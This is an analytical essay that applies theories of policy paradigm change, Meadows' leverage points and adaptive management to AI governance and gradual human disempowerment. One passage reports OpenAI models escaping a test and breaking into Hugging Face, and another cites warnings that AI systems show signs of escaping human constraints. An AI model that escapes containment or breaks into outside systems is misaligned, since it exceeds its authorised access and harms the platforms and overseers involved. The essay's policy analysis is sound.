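At the time, British governments followed the economist John Maynard Keynes in using taxes and public spending to keep unemployment low. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynes's framework could not explain. The government then made several mistakes. It underestimated inflation and agreed to wage deals tied to the cost of living, which pushed prices up further. In March 1974 it raised taxes on companies, then had to give them emergency relief that autumn. Governments also tried to hold down inflation by negotiating wage limits with the unions, until this policy collapsed in the winter before the 1979 election.

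As the failures mounted, people stopped deferring to the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. Members of Parliament forced it to release details of its secret economic model in 1976. New research institutes opened, and newspapers began to argue about economic theory. The strongest rival was monetarism, which held that governments could stop inflation by limiting growth in the money supply. Few British economists believed it, and as late as 1981, 364 economists signed a letter against the government's policy. Politicians and journalists led the change instead. After Margaret Thatcher won the 1979 election, she put monetarists on the cabinet's economic committees, brought one into the Treasury as chief economic adviser and promoted sympathetic civil servants. By 1982 the new ideas had become routine.

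A crisis alone would not have been enough. Heath, like Thatcher, was a Conservative elected on promises to lower inflation, cut taxes and shrink the state. When unemployment rose, he reversed course and she did not. Hall argues this was because Heath had no other theory to fall back on, while Thatcher could use monetarism to answer the industries and unions demanding more spending.

This comparison comes close to testing the objection about interests, because Heath and Thatcher led the same party, with many of the same backers, but acted differently. It isn't a clean test, because Thatcher had watched Heath fail and the unions were less popular by 1979. Hall also found plenty of self-interest. Monetarism gave Conservatives new reasons for cuts they had long wanted, and financial markets had pushed the previous Labour government in the same direction. It seems most likely that interests limited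 which ideas could win, and that a worked-out idea helped the government hold its course under pressure.

Hall's sequence is also only one possible path. In *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, Pemberton and Oliver built on it with a model in which a paradigm can fail without a new one completely replacing it. In their model, arguments inside the administration can matter as much as elections.

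### Two campaigns from the same decade

The monetarists had been preparing for years. The Institute of Economic Affairs, founded in 1955, published pamphlets in favor of free markets, and in 1974 Thatcher and her ally Keith Joseph set up the Centre for Policy Studies. Sympathetic journalists such as Samuel Brittan and William Rees-Mogg brought the argument to a wider public.

Meadows had herself been part of a campaign, as lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which the Club of Rome, an international group of business leaders, scientists and officials, had commissioned from MIT. Using a computer model that grew out of Forrester's work, she and her colleagues argued that if population and industry kept growing as they were, both would probably collapse within a hundred years. The book sold millions of copies. Sicco Mansholt, who was about to become president of the European Commission,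 read an early version and called for Europe to put well-being ahead of economic growth. To many readers, the 1973 oil crisis seemed to prove the book right.

Even so, governments kept growth as a goal. In 2015 the members of the United Nations made continued growth one of their development goals, with a target of at least 7 percent a year for the poorest countries.

Both campaigns had famous supporters and a crisis that seemed to confirm their warnings. Most British economists rejected monetarism, and many economists attacked *The Limits to Growth*, so expert opposition doesn't explain the different results very well. Two other differences look more important. Monetarists could tell a finance minister to announce a target for the money supply. *The Limits to Growth* described a stable economy but gave much less guidance on how a government could achieve one and survive the next election.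 Monetarism also suited a large party that wanted power. No large party wanted to campaign against growth, since governments use it to pay for pensions and create jobs without taking money from anyone.

Two cases support only tentative conclusions, especially when we know how each ended. *The Limits to Growth* didn't change governments' goals, but it helped make the environmental damage from growth a normal subject of politics. Its failure to change those goals also doesn't show that its warning was wrong.

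By 1985 the government had all but abandoned the monetarists' strict targets for the money supply, because officials found them unworkable. The targets had helped to win support for making low inflation the main aim of economic policy, and that aim remained in place.

### Statements about AI, and what people did next

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon.

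No government adopted the ban, and the leading companies kept building more capable models. Some of the rhetoric changed almost a year later, when Amodei said the industry should slow down and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is a real sacrifice, but it delays only one company by a few months, and nothing connects it to the statement.

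The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or never be built. Respondents didn't have to give anything up by choosing that answer, but a 2025 Gallup question included a tradeoff. In that survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development. About four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans therefore seem to want both a lead in AI and rules that might slow its development, and the poll doesn't show which they would give up.

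People's behavior points both ways as well, since Americans have voted against data centers while using AI more and more.

#### Trump and Xi

In September 2026 Trump was more willing to cooperate on AI in private than in public. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting safeguards. At the White House that week, President Xi Jinping urged human control of AI and Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), but they still agreed to open a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Three days later the White House obtained a voluntary safety commitment from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, named as the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese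 Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

In November, public statements about AI went further than any change people could check. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, and attributes no comment on AI to Trump. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement.

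Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how this would work. The promise also adds little, because President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Stronger evidence of a changed goal would be a published rule, a way to check compliance, or a decision by one side to give up a weapon because the weapon acted without human approval. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, but said in the same interview that American labs must keep their lead. The assumption of a race therefore seems intact, except for decisions to start wars.

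#### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, surprised many observers by warning that advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article, 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), also warned that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

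The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. It calls for firm safety limits and human control, but also for leaving industry room to experiment. It proposes starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. On November 27, the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), but this was largely an excerpt from the same essay, so it shows little more than that the editors stood by the warning.

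Earlier Chinese statements suggest that control has joined speed as a goal without replacing it. In July Xi compared AI to a legendary horse that should run both fast and steadily. 邵, 周 and 唐 (2026) explain the comparison for the state news agency in *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* ("The Dialectics of AI Development and Governance, Seen Through the Metaphor of the Thousand-Mile Horse"). The same month, 钟言 (2026) wrote on the journal's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer. Companies appear to be pursuing speed. As jacquesthibs notes, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself completely. If the government stopped such a project because nobody could supervise it, that would be good evidence that it was putting control before speed.

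#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only succeed by working around the rules. On paper, this is a third-order change in Hall's sense, because it reorders goals.

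The draft could not yet have changed how Microsoft's models behave, because the company had not used it in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft's commitment to the rule will be tested when an obedient model loses customers to a rival that finishes more tasks. Microsoft could make that commitment easy to judge by publishing how often its models fail a task because they followed the rule, and whether it later relaxes the rule.

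#### Control by whom

All these statements use "human control" to mean that someone can direct or stop an AI system. But AI that obeys people can also cause gradual disempowerment, so a goal that protected human influence would have to address how many people an institution needs to listen to.

### How close the race assumption is to failing

Hall's British case suggests looking for events that the old assumption can't explain. The race paradigm assumes the danger comes from the rival's AI. But in July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for sharing AI models. An American lead in AI did not protect this American company, and arguably helped cause the attack.

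So far both sides have interpreted such events to fit what they already believed. 钟言 cited the break-in as proof that America's market-led policy neglects safety. Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Keynesian officials similarly stretched their framework to fit events for several years before it broke down.

Authority has begun to shift, at least in public debate. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his announcement, which had 170 million views, and a reply from Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. But public attention doesn't necessarily turn into votes, and Trump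 still decides American policy. Governments also have no single alternative ready to adopt. Amodei wants a slower race, while Lifland wants a pause and a treaty, and neither plan includes much about who will have influence once obedient AI does most of the work.

### A worse paradigm, or a stronger old one

Changing a society's goals can make things worse. Hall called the British episode learning, but in a footnote quoted in *Social Learning*, he warned that governments can learn the wrong lessons just as children learn bad habits. British inflation fell from about 18 percent in 1980 to below 5 percent in 1983, while unemployment passed 3 million. Economists still argue about whether Britain could have lowered inflation without so much unemployment.

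Fear of losing control of AI could persuade governments to adopt a new paradigm in which only a few licensed companies run advanced AI, under close official supervision. This might end the race and prevent a disaster, but it would also put the technology in the hands of a few executives and officials, and everyone else could lose influence faster than before. Campaigners can reduce this danger by saying who should have more power under the new goal and by testing that goal in one agency or industry first.

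A campaign can also strengthen the view it attacks. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces". According to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026), he became more insistent after Amodei repeated the call. This is weak evidence that the campaign hardened his position, even though it looks like backlash, because Trump had wanted to win the AI race long before and agreed to the safety channel with China the same month.

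Correcting a false claim rarely makes ordinary people believe it more strongly. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no case where a correction backfired in this way. Resistance to an idea is more likely to harden when a party or leader makes opposing it a cause. In 1983 Ronald Reagan told an audience that there were "no such things as limits to growth", turning the title of Meadows' book into something to campaign against.

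Campaigners therefore face an awkward choice between winning over one party and seeking support from both. Monetarism reached government because the Conservatives adopted it, but that also gave Labour a reason to fight it. Its main goal, low inflation, lasted because Labour eventually accepted it too. Soon after returning to power in 1997, Labour let the Bank of England set interest rates independently to keep inflation low.

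## Sorting the proposed remedies by leverage level

A government that decided to put people's influence ahead of speed would still need specific measures to do so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more than a dozen, in four groups: measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning whole systems. They also warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which interventions are best.

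### The four groups and their authors' doubts

Besides economic statistics, the measuring group includes the share of popular culture that people still create, AI's role in lobbying and policing, and the complexity of new laws, which indicates whether citizens can still understand them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point for how well they serve people. The researchers also don't know how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that armed forces might not detect the loss of human influence until people had given up their authority.

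The limits include mandatory human oversight, restrictions on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and social norms against AI that is too autonomous. The more a limit costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps."

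*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) formalizes this problem for any number of developers who each gain by speeding up, whatever the others do. Dasdan proved the mathematics and checked it by computer, but it is a matter of judgment whether AI development has these payoffs. If it does, appeals for restraint will fail unless something changes the payoffs, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did.

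Kulveit and colleagues propose strengthening people's influence through faster and more representative democracy, AI output that people can understand, better forecasting, tools for collective bargaining, and AI delegates that act for individuals. They doubt direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes.

The last group is mostly research into "ecosystem alignment," which means keeping a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to people. Its main weakness is that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

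Other writers propose more specific remedies. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes lessons in using AI critically, but concedes that they do less about emotional attachment and reliance. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* points out that even the cost of a stamp discourages half-hearted applications, which AI has made almost free to send. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* examines registers for contesting AI decisions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would treat advanced AI as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and companies, with checks and balances among all four. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends research on how armed forces can use the mental abilities in which people still surpass AI.

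### Where each remedy belongs

An entry in the last column marks a placement that a reasonable reader could dispute.

| Remedy | Level | Reason | Case for another level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published measures of human influence | 6 | People learn something they did not know | None |
| Early warnings of harmful loops | 9 | People respond sooner | 6, because a warning is information |
| Mandatory human oversight | 5 | The law decides who must approve | 8, because reviewers correct errors |
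| Ban on AI owning property | 5 | The law decides who can own things | None |
| Tax on AI revenue | 7 | It slows the loop in which AI profits pay for more AI | 12, if the rate is too low to slow it |
| Subsidies for human work | 12 | They change a price | 8, if they rise as jobs disappear |
| Norms favoring human control | 2 | They change what people take for granted | 5, because norms can work as informal rules |
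| Faster, more representative democracy | 4 | It changes who can rewrite the rules | 9, if decisions only come sooner |
| Understandable AI output | 6 | People can see the reasons for a decision | 5, because a law would require it |
| Forecasting tools | 6 | People learn the likely consequences | 9, because they can act before the harm |
| Tools for collective bargaining | 8 | People can push back together | 4, if lasting new organizations result |
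| AI delegates | 8 | People can object and bargain cheaply | 6, or a step in the loss of influence |
| Research on ecosystem alignment | 3 | It could define what the whole system is for | 6, because research only adds knowledge |
| Lessons in using AI critically | 8 | People catch more errors | 6, because lessons are information |
| Small fee for each application | 7 | It slows a race to send ever more of them | 12, because a fee is a number |
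| Registers for contesting AI decisions | 8 | People can get a decision changed | 6, if nobody has to act on a complaint |
| AI as a fourth power under checks and balances | 4 | It redistributes the power to decide | 2, because it starts from a new view of AI |
| Military thinking left to people | 10 | It fixes the path that decisions take | 5, if a law reserves the work |

Kulveit and colleagues also want institutions that are robust to human obsolescence. This proposal has no leverage level because it describes a result without saying how to achieve it.

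Only two of the eighteen placements seem beyond dispute. In eleven cases the two candidate levels are at least three places apart, so many of the disagreements are not borderline. A remedy's name often omits the details that determine its level, such as the rate of a tax or whether anyone has to answer a complaint.

### What an AI delegate would change

An AI delegate is an agent that bargains, complains and makes agreements for one person, according to that person's wishes. In a plan for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives."

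*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues in detail that delegates would work as a balancing loop. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that polluters and their neighbors could settle disputes privately if bargaining were cheap. If a child on your street has asthma, delegates could charge diesel trucks for using the street, and each truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. The delegates of 10,000 residents could also unite against a polluting factory almost instantly.

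Suppose the factory's fumes cost each of those residents $50 a year, or $500,000 altogether, and cleaning them up would cost $300,000 a year. If organizing costs each resident $60, nobody will do it. If delegates can do it for a few cents, the two sides can reach a deal and the fumes stop. But the law determines who pays. The factory pays for the cleanup if it needs the residents' consent to pollute, but if it has a right to pollute, the residents have to pay it at least $300,000 a year to stop.

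Delegates therefore make bargaining cheaper without giving people anything to bargain with. They would do little for workers whose employer no longer needs them.

Delegates that institutions can ignore are only a new information flow, at level 6. A ministry could consult ten million delegates about a bill overnight and then pass it unchanged.

Delegates could even add to the loss of influence. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects them to help somewhat, but points out that companies and states will have AI representatives too. Someone who sues a large company today faces other humans, but once both sides use AI, the side that spends more on computing can have the more capable representative. A company's agents can also follow a single plan, while individuals' delegates each follow separate instructions.

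Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal AI delegates by having them trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees and then traded for them without human approval. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one the employee already had.

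In two parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned a large or small model to bargain for them. For the same item, sellers with the large model earned $2.68 more and buyers with it paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the large model in one market and the small one in the other, 17 preferred the large model's results and 11 the small one's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

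The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and consumers dealing with companies may do worse. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) warns that shoppers using small models on their own devices would lose money to merchants using large ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), 16 to 22 percent of the deals reached by the weakest models were loss-making for one side, but none of those reached by the most capable models were. Such blunders should become rare as cheap models improve, but consumers will remain at a disadvantage as long as companies can afford better ones.

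A good delegate can also harm third parties. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant helping one person while another was nearby. When a capable assistant worked out its user's goal and pursued it, the bystander lost influence in 96 percent of settings. When it tried to keep its user's options open instead, the figure was 27 percent. These were simple grid worlds, so the percentages are weak evidence about real markets, but they suggest that the harm depends heavily on the delegate's instructions. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises a related doubt about whether states' AI diplomats would end an arms race or just find cleverer ways to threaten one another.

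Oberman suggests judging an AI delegate by comparing what people get while relying on it with what they could originally have secured alone. Their goals can stay the same while their ability to pursue them without help declines. Someone who could dismiss the delegate and still manage has gained influence, while someone who couldn't has become dependent on its supplier.

Level 8 therefore seems right only if people have rights that the other side must respect, delegates good enough to use those rights, and a practical way to overrule or replace those delegates. Krier accepts part of this and would settle some questions by equal votes so that the rich can't buy every outcome. Kulveit wants a state committed to strengthening its citizens. Both depend on institutions that delegates can't provide by themselves.

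### Whether work on AI stays shallow

*Five Ps* (Nabavi and Browne, 2022) is the main earlier attempt to apply Meadows' list to AI. The first P is the problem, which people should define before they choose where to intervene. The other four are zones, ordered from shallow to deep: parameter, process, pathway and purpose. For example, a social media company whose AI spreads misinformation could adjust its algorithms (parameter), diversify its development teams (process), set up an ethics board (pathway), or aim for social cohesion instead of maximum engagement (purpose).

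Nabavi and Browne argued that most work on "responsible AI" stayed in the shallow zones. They supported this with the social media example and other people's criticisms, not a count. They mentioned an OECD collection of more than 300 AI policy initiatives but did not sort it into their zones. They dropped the claim about shallow zones from the abstract of their revised version, *Leverage zones in Responsible AI* (2023). They also acknowledged that no long-term experiments show that using Meadows' list leads to better policies.

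The main follow-up, by Ruster in *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), found obstacles in all four zones, including employees' lack of power to act on their concerns. Technical tools, such as software that checks a model for bias, reached only the parameter and process zones. This supports the original claim about tools, but the result follows partly from Ruster's definition of a technical approach as one that applies known solutions within an organization's existing structures.

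Governments have become much more active in regulating AI since 2022. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The European Union can now restrict or recall AI models. This makes it harder to argue that rules are neglected, but the number of laws doesn't show how much they change, and few of them address people's loss of influence.

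Any new count would also depend on who sorted the remedies. The essay *From Intelligence to Wisdom* lists transparency requirements for AI companies under feedback, while Nabavi and Browne group transparency with rules, one zone deeper.

### Rescoring seven remedies

Meadows' ranking leaves out political resistance. The scores below include it, and they are rough judgments, not measurements. They assume an established democracy that acts alone and adopts one remedy at a time while AI keeps improving. Each score runs from 1 to 5:

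- **Effect** is how much human influence the remedy would protect if the government carried it out fully.
- **Feasibility** is 4 if some government has already done something close, 3 if there are working trials, 2 if only much weaker versions exist, and 1 if powerful groups would resist and there is no close precedent.
- **Speed** is 5 if the remedy would work within a year and 1 if it would take more than ten.
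- **Reversibility** is how easily people could undo a mistake.

A remedy that nobody adopts achieves nothing, so the order depends on effect multiplied by feasibility. Speed and reversibility, added together, break ties.

| Remedy | Level | Effect | Feasibility | Speed | Reversibility | Effect × feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a person may refuse medical care or benefits | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
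| Planted errors to test reviewers, with published results | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Citizens' assembly that can force a vote in parliament | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Publicly funded AI delegates | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Human influence as an overriding national goal | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Low tax on AI services | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tax high enough to stop AI capital from growing | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

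Meadows' ranking would put the national goal first and the low tax last. Here the goal comes fifth, and a rule that California has already adopted for medical care comes first. The two taxes tie on the main score because the stronger one, which could slow AI's growth, is harder to pass.

The order is sensitive to feasibility, which can change quickly. A crisis can make a goal more feasible, as the failures of the 1970s did for low inflation in Britain. If one raised the national goal's feasibility from 1 to 3, the goal would score 15 and come first. So a low score is a reason not to rely on getting a new goal soon, but preparing the case for one still makes sense.

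### Remedies that need each other

The top score assumes that reviewers consider each case. If they approve the AI's refusals in a second or two, the rule's effect falls from 3 to 1 and its total from 12 to 4. Planted errors would expose such quick approvals, so the two remedies are much more effective together.

Redistribution makes people depend on the state, so it needs stronger democracy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that stronger democracy makes the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on culture. If the state then regulates culture to prevent this, it gains power over how citizens see the world, which weakens democracy. Independent media and schools could help break this cycle by protecting culture without giving officials control of it.

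Limits on AI also work better alongside slower and deeper changes. In the model from *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Ways to contest decisions, combined with guaranteed attention to the most consequential problems, postpone this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. The paper treats this as a failure. But if the model's figures are roughly right, the delay of 10 to 15 years may be about as long as a country needs to change its goals.

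## Incrementalism and adaptive management as rival approaches

Scoring remedies assumes that someone can predict what each would do to a whole society. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, thought that nobody could predict this and that governments do better by taking small steps and correcting them as they go.

### The case for small steps

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagined an official setting inflation policy. The official could rank every value at stake, from full employment to the safety of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including the abolition of markets. Or he could aim mainly to keep prices level, set most other values aside and compare a few policies close to the present one. Textbooks recommended the first method, but Lindblom thought officials used the second and were right to do so.

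The main reason for incrementalism is that people can't take in enough information at once. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, noted that the US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings on it to many thousands more. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but each develops its own goals and someone still has to coordinate them. Trying harder to survey the whole budget might make decisions worse. An official who takes a small step only has to predict how the new policy will differ from the old one, and can reverse the step if the prediction was wrong.

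Such an official will overlook things. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's answer that every important interest has a watchdog. If a farm ministry forgets about rivers, for example, anglers will complain. He called this process partisan mutual adjustment and believed it often took better account of a society's values than any single planner could.

People can also agree on a step without agreeing on a goal. One voter may want lower taxes for their own sake and another to create jobs, but both can support the same tax cut. In Lindblom's words, "democracies cannot be fussy about the terms on which their citizens reach agreement." This counts against Meadows' ranking, which suggests starting with goals. Patients, doctors protecting their incomes and people worried about AI might all support a law that only a person may refuse medical care. A campaign to make human influence the country's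 overriding goal could lose the patients and doctors.

The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "piecemeal" engineering, which tackles one urgent evil at a time, with plans to rebuild a society from a blueprint. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which measure did the damage. A sweeping plan also hurts many people, so its leaders are tempted to silence the complaints that would show them the plan is failing.

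In a 1979 article, Lindblom argued that a quick series of small steps can change a society more than a rare large reform. On this view, states and hospitals should try different rules for AI, keep what works and repeal the rest, and nobody needs to rank leverage points.

Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that later research had strengthened Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning. Hardly anyone still uses Lindblom's full incremental strategy, but parts of it, such as searching close to the present position and adapting repeatedly, are thriving in fields like computer science. A well-known weakness of searching nearby is that it can settle on the best option in the area and miss a much better one further away. Some changes also can't be made gradually, which is why Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967.

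### Policies as experiments

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling turned trial and error into a deliberate method. De Backer (2026), in *Resilience without limits*, notes that Holling's ideas developed alongside the debate over *The Limits to Growth* and as an alternative to it. Holling was interested in resilience, his term for how much disturbance a system can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system.

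One of Holling's examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that kills conifers. New Brunswick began spraying its forests in 1952. The spraying kept the trees alive, but it also preserved a large stock of the mature trees that budworms eat. The forest looked stable but had become more fragile, because the province could not stop spraying without risking a huge outbreak.

Holling and colleagues set out adaptive management in a 1978 book. Managers go through a cycle:

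1. State the objective and the rival hypotheses about how the system works.
2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts for a given policy.
3. Choose a policy that serves the objective and, where possible, helps to tell the hypotheses apart.
4. Monitor the results.
5. Revise the hypotheses and the policy, and start again.

Lindblom's official waits for someone to complain, while Holling's manager has decided in advance what to measure.

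### How often managers completed the cycle

Adaptive management became popular with environmental agencies, but few carried it through. Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who helped develop the method, reported in 1997 on 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts. Only seven had led to large experiments, and only two of those were well designed. By 2007 he knew of more than 100 attempts in fisheries and elsewhere, and in most of them nobody had run an experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who wouldn't admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of leading a program.

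A 2013 review by Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer found 61 articles that claimed to describe adaptive management in practice. The articles covered 54 projects, but only 13 met the reviewers' definition and had published monitoring data. Some of the others may have worked well without anyone publishing the results. Still, this is a poor record for a method whose purpose is learning. Most of the obstacles were institutional, and AI regulators would face them too.

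Duck hunting is the best-known success. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used four models of the mallard population to set its hunting rules. The models differ on whether hunters mostly kill ducks that would have died anyway, and on how much crowding reduces breeding. Each model predicts the next spring's population, survey crews count the ducks, and the service updates its confidence in each model:

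new weight = (old weight × probability of the count under that model) / (sum of the same product over all models)

Suppose there are only two models, each starting with a weight of 50 percent, and the count is three times as likely under the first as under the second. The first model's weight rises to 75 percent, and to 90 percent after a second such year. The service then picks one of a few preset packages of rules, using the models in proportion to their weights.

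The hunters and the agency could disagree about which model was right as long as they agreed on how to find out. But since 1997 the agency has almost always chosen the most generous package of hunting rules for the main mallard population. The program therefore shows that an agency can keep learning for decades, but it provides much less evidence about whether hunters would accept years of strict limits.

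### Three conditions

The ducks met three conditions that a gradual loss of human influence may not.

| What the method needs | Duck hunting | An insurer replacing its claims staff with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that show in time | Crews count the ducks every year | Savings show at once; wrongful refusals may not show at all |
| Steps that people can undo | The agency resets the rules every year, and ducks breed quickly | Training new reviewers takes years |
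| People able to correct course | Biologists keep their jobs and skills however many ducks hunters shoot | The people best able to spot mistakes are the ones who left |

The first condition might be the easiest to meet, because a regulator could require tests with planted errors. The duck program could already draw on aerial surveys that began in 1955, and nobody has a comparable record of human influence. Lindblom's method makes eroding goals more likely, because it compares each option with the present situation rather than with an original standard.

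The second condition is that small steps must be easy to reverse to be safe, but repealing a permission to automate doesn't bring back lost skills.

The third condition is the most serious problem. A watchdog needs some way to hurt an institution that ignores it, such as a strike, a boycott or a lost election. If gradual disempowerment removes some of these, mutual adjustment will increasingly happen among companies, agencies and their AI systems. Lindblom later described a milder form of the problem in *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he argued that business has a privileged position in democracies because governments depend on it for jobs and investment. AI could increase that dependence while reducing governments' need for workers.

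None of this shows that correction has already failed. Voters punished politicians over data centers in November 2026, and legislatures are still passing AI laws. But relying on later correction is safest while people still have the means to correct, so "wait and adjust" is a worse rule for delegation than for most other policies.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Three computer scientists have developed the most prominent recent version of this approach for AI. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, and rejected treating it as a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations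 will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives, and some of their harshest critics, score high only on the first because they assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Others score high only on the second and try to protect existing professions and procedures from change. Kapoor and colleagues want more work that takes both seriously. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would treat this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster, for example through computer simulation.

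They also favor many defenses against AI's risks, including alignment. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) support this concern, finding that AI adoption in American infrastructure such as power and water is outpacing the ability to safeguard against its risks. But resilience may not stay neglected for long. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience.

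A clear strength of this position, for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, is that it treats institutions as something people can improve. If organizations do change slowly, people also have longer to respond. *AI as Social Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, likewise argues that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. Institutions that still need some people would have some reason to listen to them.

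But some bottlenecks are places where people have influence. Requiring a licensed doctor to approve a refusal of care slows the insurer down, but it also gives the doctor a say. A reformer who looks only for delays could remove the doctor's say along with the delay. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely (2026), who advises companies, raises a related objection that organizations redesigning themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely replies that doing nothing isn't neutral either, since AI tools arrive anyway. It is sensible to ask whose consent a bottleneck requires before removing it.

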